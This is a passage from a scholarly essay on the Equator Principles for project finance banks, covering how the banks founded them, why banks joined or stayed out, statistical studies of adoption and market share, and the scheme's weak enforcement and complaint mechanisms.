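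WestLB ran into trouble over one such loan, which financed an oil pipeline across Ecuador. The bank had relied on the client's consultants, who reported that the project met the World Bank's policies. The German state of North Rhine-Westphalia owned 43 per cent of WestLB, and its politicians held parliamentary hearings on the pipeline. In September 2002 Robert Goodland, a former World Bank environmental specialist commissioned by campaign groups, reported "substantial violations" of the four World Bank policies that applied. Local protests caused costly delays, but the operators finished the pipeline.

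Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs rely mainly on persuasion, but these campaigners could also reach a bank's customers and shareholders, and in WestLB's case the politicians who controlled a large part of its shares, so they did not need to convince loan officers that the villagers mattered.

### From a lost deal to a common standard

In 2001 ABN Amro was bidding to arrange financing for an oil project in Venezuela. The bank said its policy was to apply the World Bank's standards to such projects. An American bank offered to finance the project without them and won the deal. The next day Herman Mulder, ABN Amro's vice-president for group risk management, happened to have a breakfast meeting with Peter Woicke, the head of the IFC. Mulder told him about the lost deal and the growing effect of campaigns on project lending, and Woicke suggested bringing the main project lenders together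 to compare experiences.

The two men listed the dozen largest project lenders and sent the invitations jointly, so that the meeting would not look like the IFC's or ABN Amro's scheme. According to Wright, nine banks came to the workshop at ABN Amro's London offices. O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer, who date it to October 2002, name only ABN Amro, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB, the four that afterwards led the work. Three of these banks and the IFC presented projects that had run into trouble. Citigroup then proposed a common framework, and by the end of the morning the bankers had moved from discussing whether environmental and social problems mattered to discussing what to do about them. Such a discussion was unusual, because the banks were competitors that normally dealt with one another only over individual loans.

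The four banks formed a working group, with Glen Armstrong of the IFC as technical adviser. They considered writing their own standard, perhaps only for oil, gas and mining, but that would have taken a long time and they expected to disagree over individual provisions. The IFC's policies were strong on resettlement and Indigenous peoples, and the World Bank's pollution guidelines were the best known in industry. Armstrong told Wright that the IFC did not force the choice, and that it had to be something the banks wanted to do.

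The IFC and the World Bank supplied the content of the Principles, but they didn't control how the banks used it. The banks left out the IFC's disclosure policy and its list of activities that it will not finance. Rules that bound the IFC's own lending, and that outsiders could enforce through its complaints procedures, became voluntary when the banks adopted them. Wright finds that nobody, including the IFC, could challenge this. The IFC also had its own reasons to want private banks to adopt similar rules. In January 2003 its ombudsman's office reported that some staff feared losing clients to banks that were more "pragmatic" about environmental and social problems.

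In February 2003, Citigroup hosted a second workshop near Greenwich in London, where the working group presented a draft called the "Greenwich Principles". The discussion was heated. Several banks worried about the legal consequences, and some observers doubted that rules designed for a public lender would suit commercial ones. According to a banker who took part, many banks that had largely escaped the campaigns wondered why they should fix something that wasn't broken.

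The banks also showed the draft to campaign groups. In January, more than a hundred of these groups had published the Collevecchio Declaration, in which they called on banks to consider sustainability in all their business, accept responsibility for the harm their loans caused, and give affected people influence over decisions. The groups criticised the draft because it had no reporting requirement, no way to check compliance and no secretariat. The banks largely ignored these points, and argued that client confidentiality limited what they could disclose.

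In April the four leading banks announced that they would adopt the framework. They wanted at least ten banks at the launch, but a month beforehand the main promoters still only hoped to get that many. At a meeting in Düsseldorf in May, some banks wanted precise rules, so that everyone would apply them in the same way, and others wanted more discretion. Some would join only if the rules exempted projects under US$50 million. By then the standard had a new name, partly because some bankers feared that critics would turn "Greenwich" into "greenwash". Ten banks announced the Principles in June at the IFC's annual meeting for bankers.

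A banker at one of the British founders later told O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer that the Principles had moved so quickly because they were loose, informal and voluntary. He thought the banks would still have been debating if the Principles had involved formal governance and legal obligations. The theory of clubs describes this trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, and the founders chose more members.

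### How far to trust the bankers

Wright wanted to interview project finance executives from all ten founding banks, and his list of interviewees includes people from eight. He avoided public relations staff, promised confidentiality and asked different people the same questions. He still warns that his evidence is biased in favour of the Principles, because executives who had negotiated them had a stake in the Principles' reputation, and banks criticised for staying out were less likely to talk to him.

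O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer recorded their interviews and sent the transcripts to the interviewees for approval, and some edited and expanded theirs at length. Such edits can correct mistakes, but they also let a banker make a decision sound better. The two teams held their interviews between two and five years after the launch, when the Principles already looked like a success. A banker who signed in 2003 because he feared boycotts might honestly remember, by 2007, that he had seen the business case all along.

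The two studies are also not fully independent. Both teams interviewed BankTrack's coordinator and staff of the Rainforest Action Network and Friends of the Earth, and O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer cite Wright's published work for parts of the early history. Their agreement that campaigns caused the banks to act is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

Amalric used the reasons that banks gave publicly when they joined. These date from the time of the decision, but the banks wrote them for publicity. Interviews are more reliable on who met whom and who objected to what, since people at the same meeting can correct one another. They cannot correct a banker's account of his own motives in the same way, so the banks' actions are better evidence of motive than their explanations.

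### Why the founders signed

The evidence is strongest for reputation as a motive. Wright concludes that a shared concern for reputational risk led the banks to negotiate. All four leading banks had been targets of campaigns, and all four acknowledged the campaigns' influence publicly and in interviews with O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer. The banks' behaviour fits what they said, as those under attack did the drafting while those that had largely escaped campaigns saw little need for it. Statistical studies are needed to estimate the size of the effect.

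Five of the ten founders said publicly that they wanted a common standard. Interviewees described this as a wish for a "level playing field", and it follows from the concern for reputation. A well-known bank with many retail customers has to turn down or improve a controversial project, and a less exposed competitor can then take the business, as happened to ABN Amro in Venezuela. In the first of Amalric's three explanations, the exposed banks created the Principles to impose their own costs on everyone else. A former head of project finance at one of the Dutch founders similarly said that the founders wanted a critical mass, because banks outside the Principles would then find it difficult to arrange a loan that did not comply.

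Amalric's second explanation, credit risk, is harder to assess. He argues that the World Bank had in effect been checking projects for commercial lenders, which could treat its participation as a sign of quality. Campaigners were pressing it to withdraw from large dams and mines, which would have left the banks to do the checking themselves. A common standard would let them pass most of the cost to borrowers. This explains why banks would want borrowers to pay for the impact assessment, but Amalric admits that it doesn't explain why these ten banks took the lead. He also gives no direct evidence that the founders expected the World Bank to withdraw.

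O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer argue that the founders recast the campaigners' moral demands as a problem of risk management because project lenders already thought in those terms. A proposal about risk could pass a credit committee more easily than one about justice. So bankers who say the Principles were about risk may be describing how they sold the idea to their colleagues rather than what first drew them to it.

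The record contains little clear evidence of conviction, though some bankers probably had it. Armstrong recalled that Mulder was strongly interested in the subject before the talks began. But Armstrong's evidence for this included ABN Amro's forestry policy, which the bank wrote after the palm oil controversy. An employee of the Australian founding bank remembered the Principles as potentially groundbreaking, but said the bank took them seriously because the market leaders were involved.

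There is little sign that the banks wanted to prevent legislation, and Wright mentions no threatened law in describing the meetings. Amalric's third explanation, that the banks wanted a say in the World Bank's own rules, comes closest to that motive. Eleven signatories wrote to the World Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, about a review of its lending for oil, gas and mining, and called themselves important stakeholders because they had adopted its policies. They opposed a proposal that the World Bank should invest only in countries that already had good governance, and raised concerns about requiring local people's "prior informed consent". Because they wrote after the launch, the letter is better evidence of how the banks used their membership than of why they joined.

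The founders' motives therefore only partly match the norm life cycle. Wright compares three theories of international relations and finds that each explains part of the history. State power best explains how environmental review took hold in public lenders, shared ideas about proper conduct explain how it spread to commercial banking, and self-interest best explains why the banks signed. On this account, changing norms determined what the public would accept from a lender, and the banks then worked out the cheapest way to provide it.

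### Founders and followers

The public reasons Amalric lists for adopting the Principles differ clearly between founders and followers. Half of the founders mentioned a common standard, but none of the 15 institutions that joined over the next year did. Of those 15, thirteen cited social responsibility, Royal Bank of Canada cited risk management, and Amalric records no reason for the remaining one. The change is not the shift from campaigners' influence to peers' influence that the norm life cycle implies.

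The followers had no need to call for a common standard, because one already existed when they joined. This is a simpler explanation than that they were more principled than the founders, which would be odd if conviction matters most at the start. Amalric adds that many were probably going to comply anyway. Norton Rose, a law firm, advised its clients in June 2003 that banks arranging a loan might want to apply the Principles just to be sure of finding enough lenders. A bank in that position could sign at little extra cost and take credit for being responsible.

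O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer spoke to three banks that joined between June and October 2003 and three that joined between November 2005 and September 2007. The early joiners said they trusted the Principles because of the banks already involved. By the time the later group joined, signatories were reportedly arranging more than 70 per cent of project finance deals. Staff at a French bank in the later group recalled that its project lenders had already asked to join because "the market is asking for it", and that the IFC and other banks had encouraged its top managers to sign.

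Much of this was commercial necessity, though it looks like the peer pressure that Finnemore and Sikkink predict. A bank that wanted to share its loans with signatories had to meet their conditions, whether or not it cared what they thought of it. Granovetter's threshold model explains this just as well without assuming that banks seek esteem. The founders' 30 per cent of the market is also close to Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold, but only if we count money lent rather than banks.

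Founders and followers also differed less than a two-stage theory suggests. Banks were already influencing their peers before the launch, when the four leading banks recruited the other six. Campaigns may have continued to matter afterwards, since Amalric notes that most of the followers, like most of the founders, had large retail businesses and came from countries with active NGOs.

By 2007 the Principles had about forty signatories, but only 10 to 15 were active in running them. The active banks concluded that some of the others were using membership for publicity. Some later members did little project finance, the business that the Principles cover, and a few did none. Those few could not have joined to reduce the credit risk of their project loans or to find partners for them, so reputation was their most likely motive.

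### Banks that stayed out

Of the 25 institutions that had joined by June 2004, 22 came from Europe or North America. The others were Westpac, Mizuho of Japan and Unibanco of Brazil. Interviews with signatories are only indirect evidence of why other banks stayed out. According to Wright's history, hesitant banks feared legal consequences and losing business to less demanding competitors, and banks that had escaped the campaigns saw no urgent problem. Staying out may also have helped some banks win business. Amalric repeats a rumour, reported by BankTrack, that some banks outside the Principles were advertising their lack of standards to borrowers. A rumour from a campaign group is weak evidence, but the incentive was real, since an American bank had won the Venezuelan deal this way.

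Guo (2021), in *A Critical Study of the Role of Chinese Banks in Sustainable Development*, interviewed 15 people who worked at seven Chinese banks. Three of these banks had adopted the Principles (Industrial Bank, Bank of Jiangsu and Bank of Huzhou) and four had not. By the end of 2021 five Chinese banks had joined, none of them state-owned.

Guo finds that the authorities largely direct what Chinese banks do about social responsibility and sustainable development. The managers who favoured joining the Principles wanted to learn from them and to build links with other financial institutions. Guo also finds political motives for joining, and concludes that banks' decisions depended on outside pressure, their internal organisation, their resources and their borrowers.

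This suggests one reason the spread of the Principles might stop at a particular group of banks. The obvious peers of a large state-owned Chinese bank are the other state-owned banks, none of which had signed. If each was waiting for another to go first, or for a signal from the government, growing membership in Europe would have made little difference. Granovetter's model produces this result if each bank pays attention mainly to others of its own kind.

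A bank could also stay out of the Principles without rejecting the norm. A state-owned bank could assess its projects because Chinese policy required it to, and see no benefit in adopting a foreign code with similar requirements.

Guo's interviewees were also explaining past decisions, and a Chinese banker may find it prudent to say that his bank follows government policy. With seven banks, it is hard to tell which difference between them mattered. The state-owned banks have different owners from the five adopters, but they may also differ in size, borrowers and need for foreign partners. Any of these differences could explain why none of them had joined.

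## Statistical studies of which banks adopted and when

Researchers with larger samples than Guo's seven banks can compare adopters with other banks on several characteristics at once. Their studies show fairly well which banks joined and when, but give weaker evidence of why, because researchers can't randomly assign banks to partners and see which ones sign.

### Sixty adopters in twelve years

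The most detailed of these studies is by Contreras and colleagues, who used a commercial database of syndicated loans. It records 3,845 project finance loans between 2003 and 2014 and 761 lead arrangers, 60 of which had adopted the Equator Principles by the end of 2014. The researchers excluded another 17 institutions that joined in those years, because these institutions always arranged loans alone, dealt in project bonds, or only put money into loans that others had arranged.

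| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New adopters | 14 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 18 | 22 | 28 | 35 | 40 | 47 | 50 | 54 | 55 | 59 | 60 |

Nearly a quarter of the adopters joined in the first year. Adoptions then averaged 5.5 a year from 2004 to 2009 and 2.6 a year from 2010 to 2014. Contreras and colleagues conclude that adoption gained no momentum and, if anything, lost it after 2009. The Principles lacked the slow start of the standard S-shaped curve in diffusion research. *Analyzing the Constitutive Conditions for a Self-Energizing Effect of CSR Standards* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2009) summarises that curve as one in which adoption is slow until it reaches a threshold, then accelerates, then levels off.

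The full list of signatories grew from ten names in June 2003 to 60 in June 2008, according to *Equator Principles Celebrate Five Years of Positive Environmental Impact*, a press release from the signatories carried by elEconomista. Contreras and colleagues count 92 at the beginning of 2018, so growth slowed from ten new members a year to between three and four. But the list later reached 138, before the recent departures, so growth must have picked up again after the study's data end. "No momentum" is a fair description of 2003 to 2014 among banks that arrange loans together, but not of the whole history.

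### Larger banks, mostly European and North American

Scholtens and Dam (2007) found in *Banking on the equator* that adopters were significantly larger than other banks and had significantly different social, ethical and environmental policies. Most of the other characteristics they compared did not differ significantly. Loan data also show that adopters were larger. In a typical observation, an adopter had arranged about ten project loans in the previous year and a non-adopter about five.

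Half of the sixty adopters came from Western Europe, a sixth from the United States and Canada, and none from Eastern Europe. Oceania had only 16 lead arrangers, but four of them joined.

Wright and Rwabizambuga (2006), in *Institutional pressures, corporate reputation and voluntary codes of conduct*, attribute the regional pattern to the institutions of a bank's home country. Banks in Europe and North America face particularly strong pressure on their reputations because civil society groups there campaign against named companies. Adopters also tend to come from countries with strong regulatory systems. Campaigns could push banks to join by threatening the reputations of those that stay out, while strict regulation at home may make joining easier because the bank already does some of what the Principles require. Counting adopters by region cannot separate these effects or explain why two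 banks from the same city decide differently.

### Measuring pressure from partners

Contreras and colleagues studied loan syndicates to explain adoption. In an earlier version of the work, *Self-Regulation in Collaborative Environments*, Bos, Contreras and Kleimeier (2016) argue that when a signatory arranges a loan with a non-signatory, the signatory does most of the environmental checking but both banks benefit, so the signatory can reduce its future work by getting its partner to sign. They find that the pressure to sign grows the longer the banks work together.

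The 2019 study measures the relationship as a share of each bank's loans. Suppose North Bank, the signatory from the dam example, arranged 20 project loans in the past five years and East Bank arranged six, including three that the two banks arranged together. "Peer pressure" on East Bank is the share of North Bank's loans that involve East Bank, which is 15 per cent. "Susceptibility" is the share of East Bank's loans that involve North Bank, which is 50 per cent. Both measures would be zero if North Bank had not signed.

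The third measure is pressure from outside the industry. BankTrack publishes a list of projects it calls "dodgy deals", and the study records whether a bank had financed any of them in the previous year.

The researchers put these measures into a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical statisticians use to study survival times. It estimates the chance that an event happens in the next period to someone to whom it has not yet happened. For bank *i* in year *t*, the model is

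λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁ × peer pressure + β₂ × susceptibility + β₃ × external pressure + β₄ × controls)

Here λ₀(t) is the baseline rate of adoption, which can vary freely over time, and the other terms multiply it. If the baseline chance of joining this year is 2 per cent, a hazard ratio of 1.5 makes it about 3 per cent. The model also allows for banks that never join. The controls include the bank's market share, the size of the project finance market and the region of the bank's headquarters.

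Each of the 18,729 observations is one pair of lead arrangers in one year. There are 12,544 different pairs, so most appear only once or twice. These are the main estimates, with market share measured by the value of loans:

| Measure | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Peer pressure, per percentage point | 1.015 |
| Susceptibility, per percentage point | 1.047 |
| Financed a listed "dodgy deal", for a bank of average market share | 1.672 |
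| Further multiplier on that effect, per extra percentage point of market share | 0.628 |
| Partner is a signatory, at average levels of shared business | 1.056 (not statistically significant) |
| Share of the bank's loans arranged with this partner, signatory or not | 0.895 |
| Share of the partner's loans arranged with this bank, signatory or not | 1.004 |
| Market share, per percentage point | 1.423 |

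### From 1.015 to 33 per cent

The ratio of 1.015 applies to each percentage point of a partner's loans that it arranges with the bank in question. That share is 1.0 per cent at the 10th percentile of the sample and 16.7 per cent at the 90th, a difference of 15.7 points. Raising 1.015 to the power 15.7 gives about 1.26, so a bank under strong peer pressure was about 26 per cent more likely to adopt in a given year than one under weak pressure.

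The study's abstract gives 33 per cent rather than 26. The difference probably comes from the table's row for all partners, signatories or not. In that row, each extra point of a bank's importance to its partner makes adoption slightly more likely, by a factor of 1.004. Multiplying this by the ratio specific to signatories gives about 1.019 per point and 1.34 over the whole range, which matches the abstract after rounding. The 33 per cent therefore compares a bank that is important to a signatory with one that is not, while the 26 per cent covers only the part of the effect that depends on the partner having signed.

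At average levels of shared business, having a signatory as a partner raised a bank's rate of joining by about 6 per cent, and that estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers call the average effect "rather small". The two earlier figures therefore do not mean that working with a signatory makes a bank a third more likely to join.

### Banks that depended on signatories joined less

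The susceptibility ratio, 1.047 per point, is harder to interpret because it has to be multiplied by the ratio for concentration on any one partner, which is 0.895 per point. The product is about 0.94, so a bank was about 6 per cent less likely to join for each extra point of its business that it did with a signatory. The susceptibility ratio is above 1 only because the fall was steeper when the partner had not signed, so it doesn't show that banks became keener to join as they depended more on a signatory.

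The study's curves show that after twelve years the adoption rate was about 30 per cent for banks whose loans were concentrated on a signatory and 65 per cent for banks whose loans were spread thinly.

Contreras and colleagues suggest that a bank which often works with signatories learns their procedures and becomes a good partner without signing, and stays free to finance other projects without the checks. Arithmetic may also explain some of the result. A bank that arranged two loans in five years, one of them with North Bank, has a concentration of 50 per cent whatever its environmental views. Small project lenders therefore tend to score high on this measure, and they rarely joined. The correlation between a bank's concentration on one partner and the (logged) number of loans it arranged is −0.44. The model controls for market share, but this may not remove the whole effect.

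### Controversial deals and the size of the bank

A bank of average market share was 67 per cent more likely to adopt if it had financed a project on BankTrack's list the year before. This agrees with the interviews, in which bankers said campaigns had influenced them. The researchers expected a stronger effect for large banks, which are easier to shame, but found a weaker one. Each extra percentage point of market share multiplies the ratio of 1.67 by 0.628, so the effect disappears at a market share of about 1.6 per cent, which is 1.1 points above the average of 0.5 per cent.

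The study's explanation is that large banks already have a good name in the market and more business to lose. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the big targets of the campaigns led the founding of the Principles. But the two findings may concern different banks. Several of the largest project lenders had signed in 2003, so the large banks still able to respond to a listing in later years had already declined once. A large bank that had resisted earlier campaigns would probably resist the next one too.

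### How firm the estimates are

The peer-pressure result weakens when the researchers add balance-sheet data, which they could find for about half of the observations (9,284). The peer-pressure ratio falls to about 1.009 when they control for market share, and to 1.004, which is not statistically significant, when they control for the bank's equity instead. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of peer pressure, these ratios correspond to increases of 15 per cent and 6 per cent in the likelihood of adoption. Equity itself is a strong predictor. The effect of controversial deals also loses its statistical significance in most of these versions, though the estimates still point the same way. Contreras and colleagues describe the results as in line with the main ones, but although the direction is the same, the evidence is weaker.

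They also estimated the model on a random 90 per cent of the data and used it to predict the rest, with similar results. Since the same bank can appear in both parts with different partners, this tests whether the estimates are stable but provides little evidence of how well they would predict the choices of new banks.

More seriously, the model appears to count far more than sixty adoptions. The study sets its outcome to one if a bank "adopts or has adopted" the Principles, which is true of 3,524 observations. The published log-likelihood, a measure of fit that grows in size with the number of events, is about −30,000. In a Cox model without explanatory variables, each event can add at most the natural logarithm of the number of observations, here about 9.8, so reaching 30,000 takes more than 3,000 events. The model seems to have counted nearly every year of a bank's membership as a new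 adoption, once for each partner.

If that is right, the hazard ratios reflect who was a member at least as much as when banks joined. A bank that signed in 2003 could appear to respond to a partner that signed in 2006. This would also help explain why the study's curves reach 40 to 55 per cent when only 8 per cent of arrangers ever joined. The yearly counts are unaffected because they do not depend on the model.

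### Partners who influence and partners who resemble

Even a perfectly specified model of this kind would leave a more basic doubt about whether partners influence each other. Banks tend to choose partners like themselves, and if similar banks make similar decisions, partners will adopt together even when neither affects the other.

Suppose there are a hundred banks. Fifty have branches in cities with active campaigners, and each of these has a 40 per cent chance of adopting. The other fifty have no branches in such cities, and each has a 4 per cent chance. No bank is influenced by what its partners do, but banks of each kind arrange 80 per cent of their loans with their own kind.

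If a randomly chosen bank's partner has adopted, the partner is probably exposed, so the bank probably is too. The bank then has a 31 per cent chance of adopting, against about 20 per cent if its partner has not adopted. The partner's adoption therefore appears to make the bank 58 per cent more likely to adopt, even though this example includes no peer pressure. That is a larger effect than the one Contreras and colleagues report.

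Syndicate partners can also be subject to the same outside influences. For example, one campaign group may write to all of them, or one law firm may advise them all. The banks would then join at about the same time without influencing one another.

As precautions, the study measures a partner's status a year earlier and controls for market share and for eight world regions. But the regions are broad. Western Europe is a single region that contains half of the adopters and many banks that never joined, so the control cannot distinguish a Dutch retail bank targeted by activists from a specialist lender unknown to campaigners. The peer-pressure ratio falls once equity enters the model, as one would expect if similarity between partners explained some of the apparent peer pressure.

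Contreras and colleagues compare a partner's membership to the treatment in Aral and Walker's work on how people adopt products through online networks, which included a large experiment. In an experiment the researcher assigns the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, but banks decided for themselves whether to sign. A better test would use changes in partnership unrelated to the Principles. If a merger between lenders gave a bank a signatory as a partner, and the bank then joined sooner than similar banks without such a partner, influence would be the more likely explanation.

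The mechanism is also open to question. Contreras and colleagues cite Scholtens and Dam's finding that hiring specialists and carrying out the checks costs only a very small fraction of a project's advisory fee, and argue that non-signatories therefore have little reason to resist the pressure. But if the checks cost that little, signatories also have little to gain by sharing the work. Eisenbach, Schiereck and colleagues (2014), in *Sustainable Project Finance, the Adoption of the Equator Principles and Shareholder Value*, found no evidence that syndicates excluded non-adopters, though Contreras and colleagues cite the same work as finding that signatories lend with one another more often than with outsiders. A bank that stays out may therefore get somewhat fewer invitations from signatories, but it does not lose access to the market.

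These findings don't rule out peer pressure, which staff at the French signatory described directly. The interviews are better evidence that peer pressure had some influence, and the regressions suggest that its average effect was modest.

### Whether joining paid

Other studies measure how investors responded. An event study uses the movement of the whole market to estimate how a share's price would have moved on the day of an announcement without the news. Researchers treat the difference between the actual and estimated movements, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the news. Scholtens and Dam found that shareholders did not react negatively when banks adopted the Principles, and concluded that banks adopt to signal responsible conduct. Eisenbach and colleagues found positive abnormal returns, which they took as support for the idea that the Principles protect a bank's reputation.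 They also found that adopters outperformed the global project finance market, especially in market share.

The safest conclusion is that investors did not punish banks for signing. Project finance is such a small part of a commercial bank's business that even a large change in its profits would barely move the share price. Ten banks announced on the same day in June 2003, so any other news about large banks that day would have affected all ten prices. Any link between signing and market share may exist because successful project lenders were more likely to join.

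A cross-country comparison, *Environmental risk management and financial performance in the banking industry*, tries to deal with this last problem by modelling which banks choose to join before estimating what happens to them. Adoption was associated with more funding activity and a larger share of income from interest in developed countries, and with less of both in developing countries. If joining helps a bank whose customers and partners value membership but loses it business where they do not, that would fit the concentration of early members in Europe and North America. The difference between the two groups of countries is also a reason to be cautious about averaging all adopters together, as most of these studies do.

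Pokharel and AlQahtani studied 204 American financial firms from 2005 to 2024, including insurers, asset managers and private equity firms as well as banks. Firms that did more to protect biodiversity, restore ecosystems or manage their supply chains had higher "EP scores", especially if they were large. The score measures a firm's commitment to managing environmental issues in project financing, not whether it signed the Principles. Many firms in the sample also rarely lend to projects. The study is therefore better evidence that firms with one environmental policy tend to have others than that any one policy leads a firm to join the Principles.

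Pokharel and AlQahtani use instrumental variables to try to establish whether a firm's environmental initiatives cause it to commit to the Principles. A valid instrument changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome in no other way. One of their instruments is the initiatives of the firm's peers, which is valid only if peers have no direct influence on the firm's commitment. Contreras and colleagues' main finding is that peers do have such an influence.

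### What "85 per cent of the market" counted

Sixty adopters made up about 8 per cent of the 761 lead arrangers, but accounts of the Principles regularly say that signatories covered most of the market. According to Wright, more than 60 adopting banks accounted for over 85 per cent of global project finance. Haack and colleagues, citing a 2008 publication by Bergius, say that over 85 per cent of cross-border project finance in 2007 followed the Principles.

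Estimates of the Principles' market share depend on what is counted. Caceres and Ellis (2006), in the trade journal article *IJ first half review*, added up project finance debt in emerging markets in the first half of that year. Signatories underwrote US$10 billion, or 34 per cent. Other lenders underwrote US$18 billion in deals where at least one lead arranger was a signatory, and counting those deals as compliant brought the total to US$28 billion, or 93 per cent. Caceres and Ellis add that the figure of 80 per cent, widely quoted at the time, was based on global project value instead of emerging-market debt.

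| What the figure counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories among all lead arrangers | 2003–2014 | 8% |
| Signatories' own lending, emerging markets | First half of 2006 | 34% |
| All debt in deals with at least one signatory as lead arranger, emerging markets | First half of 2006 | 93% |
| Debt "subject to" the Principles, emerging markets | 2007 | 71% |
| Cross-border project finance done according to the Principles | 2007 | Over 85% |

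The 71 per cent comes from the signatories' anniversary press release, which credits data from the same trade journal. The signatories' own 2007 figure for emerging markets was therefore lower than the widely quoted figure for cross-border lending. The number also changed meaning when it was repeated. The IFC (2007) announced that lenders used its standards in close to 90 per cent of emerging-market project finance, "representing $28 billion in 2006". The $28 billion is probably Caceres and Ellis's figure, which covered only half of that year and counted every deal with a signatory among its arrangers.

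The broad count is partly justified because lenders in a syndicate share the same terms, as the dam example showed. But it includes a whole deal even if only one signatory takes part. A group of 25 lead arrangers, some of them signatories, arranged US$5.8 billion of debt for the PetroRabigh petrochemical complex, nearly a fifth of all the debt in the survey. The largest outside lender was JBIC, a Japanese state bank with its own environmental guidelines, which observers widely regarded as comparable to the Principles. The broad count includes US$4.7 billion lent by JBIC, though the bank might well have asked for similar checks without the Principles.

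### Looking for a tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put the tipping point for a norm at a third of all states. The Principles never came near a third of lead arrangers, and the 14 banks that adopted them in 2003 made up 2 per cent of the total. But the founders already accounted for close to a third of the money, and the share of deals that included a signatory had probably passed a third by the launch or soon after.

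Adoption does not accelerate under any of these denominators. As membership grew from 14 to 60, the share of remaining arrangers that joined each year fell by about half, from roughly 0.75 per cent in 2004–2009 to 0.4 per cent in 2010–2014. (These figures are rough because not all 761 arrangers were active every year.) In a simple threshold model with many hesitant banks, the share should have risen. Contreras and colleagues suggest that the initial group was too small to start a bandwagon, and recommend that future codes recruit a large pool of institutions at the outset. Their explanation fits better when the group's size is measured by the number of banks than by the amount of money.

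If there was a cascade, it was short and confined to the largest project lenders. By Amalric's estimate, the signatories' market share rose from 30 to 75 per cent within a year, a change that yearly counts of banks are too coarse to show. Granovetter's model allows for this if the big lenders watch one another and the other 700 arrangers watch somebody else. Contreras and colleagues found that the first 14 adopters exerted about the same peer pressure on each partner as later ones did, with ratios of 1.014 and 1.015. The later data therefore show little sign that a founder's signature had special influence, as a critical state's would.

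Wide coverage may even have slowed adoption. Once most large deals included a signatory, a bank outside the Principles could take part in loans with full environmental checks, learn how those checks worked, and still lend elsewhere without them. China Development Bank, for instance, began briefings on joining after it started to work more closely with Barclays, but it was among the state-owned banks that had not signed by the end of 2021.

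## Whether adoption changed what banks financed

Signing the Equator Principles without changing how loans are made is an example of decoupling, an idea that dates to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. Outsiders' expectations often get in the way of an organisation's business, so the organisation sets up policies and offices to satisfy them and keeps these apart from its main work. Schoeneborn, Haack and Wickert (2011), in *Von rhetorischer zu organisationaler Realität*, distinguish a standard's breadth (how many firms adopt it) from its depth (how far it changes what those firms do).

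Signing can also change nothing if a bank already follows the standards. Many bankers told Wright that they had applied the World Bank's standards to some loans before 2003. If a bank had applied them to every loan, its full compliance after signing would not show that the Principles had made any difference.

### Where an effect would show

Refused loans would be the plainest evidence that adoption changed what banks financed, but there is little record of them. Signatories report only deals that reached financial close, the point at which the financing is final, so refused projects never appear in their figures. Refusals may also be rare by design because, according to the Equator Principles website, each bank should assume that any client can comply with "sufficient willingness and time".

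Most of the effect should therefore show up as changes to projects, like the extra compensation in Dam Co's action plan. To find real cases, a researcher would need loan documents that banks treat as confidential, and would then have to work out whether the bank, the sponsors, the host government or a development bank in the same deal caused each change.

The best evidence would compare the harm done by similar projects with and without a signatory among the lenders. But sponsors who dislike the checks may avoid signatories, in which case the signatories' projects would do less harm even if the checks achieved nothing. Syndicated lending can instead hide a real effect, because a signatory's conditions also apply to the other lenders' loans to the same project. By 2006, this left little project debt in emerging markets that was free of those conditions and could serve as a comparison.

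### Who checks the signatories

New signatories spend around 18 months on probation, according to the Equator Principles' *Becoming a Signatory* page. In that time a bank must complete the training, show that it is improving its procedures, submit a full report, pay its fees and undergo an independent review. Full signatories repeat the review at least every three years and include a summary in their annual report. The reviewer samples transactions and checks whether the bank's procedures and division of responsibilities fulfil each of the ten Principles. The review mainly tests the bank's management, so a bank could pass even if the people living near a dam it financed had never heard of the project's complaints channel.

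The annual report gives figures on the bank's deals and describes how it applies the Principles. A bank names a project only if the client consents, and new signatories can leave out names and numbers in their first year. The Office of the Equator Principles, which administers the scheme, checks that each report has arrived and contains the minimum information. It does no "assurance or verification" of the data or of how banks apply the Principles, according to the Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* page.

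The penalties have mostly concerned reporting and fees. Under the Equator Principles Association's *Governance Rules* (2022), a bank that failed to report received a reminder after one month and a second, copied to its chief executive, after two, and lost its membership after four. A bank could also lose its membership for not paying its fee. The rules prohibited members from lending to projects that would not comply, but contained no procedure for expelling a member that did so. Members also gave up the right to sue one another over their conduct as members, except for fraud, so a careful bank had no formal remedy against a careless one that damaged their shared reputation. These rules applied until 2024, when the signatories dissolved the Association as a legal entity and adopted new Signatory Rules.

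Potoski and Prakash recommend that clubs have "swords" to enforce their rules, but those of the Equator Principles are weak. Each bank carries out its own reviews, disclosure depends on clients' consent and, under the 2022 rules, there are almost no sanctions for a bad loan.

### The complaints body that never came

Principle 6 obliges borrowers on the riskiest projects to set up a complaints channel for local people. They can use it to complain about the borrower, but the scheme has no body to rule on complaints about the bank. BankTrack asked for a formal channel to the Association in 2010, when the signatories adopted their first governance rules. In 2019, 79 organisations asked for a central and independent body in a letter published on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's page *79 organisations call on Equator Principles Association to develop a grievance mechanism*. When it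 released EP4 that year, the Association promised to consider the idea.

In 2023, BankTrack took the matter to a United Nations working group, citing the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask industry schemes to make effective complaint mechanisms available. The Equator Principles Steering Committee (2024) replied that the signatories already meet this duty because they expect every project to have an effective complaint channel and have published guidance on running one. It also said that some banks have their own complaints procedures and that the Office puts people with concerns in touch with the bank. By July 2026, BankTrack was reporting that the current chair had ruled out a body for the whole scheme.

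The committee has a reasonable point about ordinary complaints, since a local office can sort out a late compensation payment faster than an international committee. But a villager who thinks the bank should never have accepted the impact assessment would have to complain to the borrower that produced it or the bank that accepted it.

### What bankers said and what banks reported

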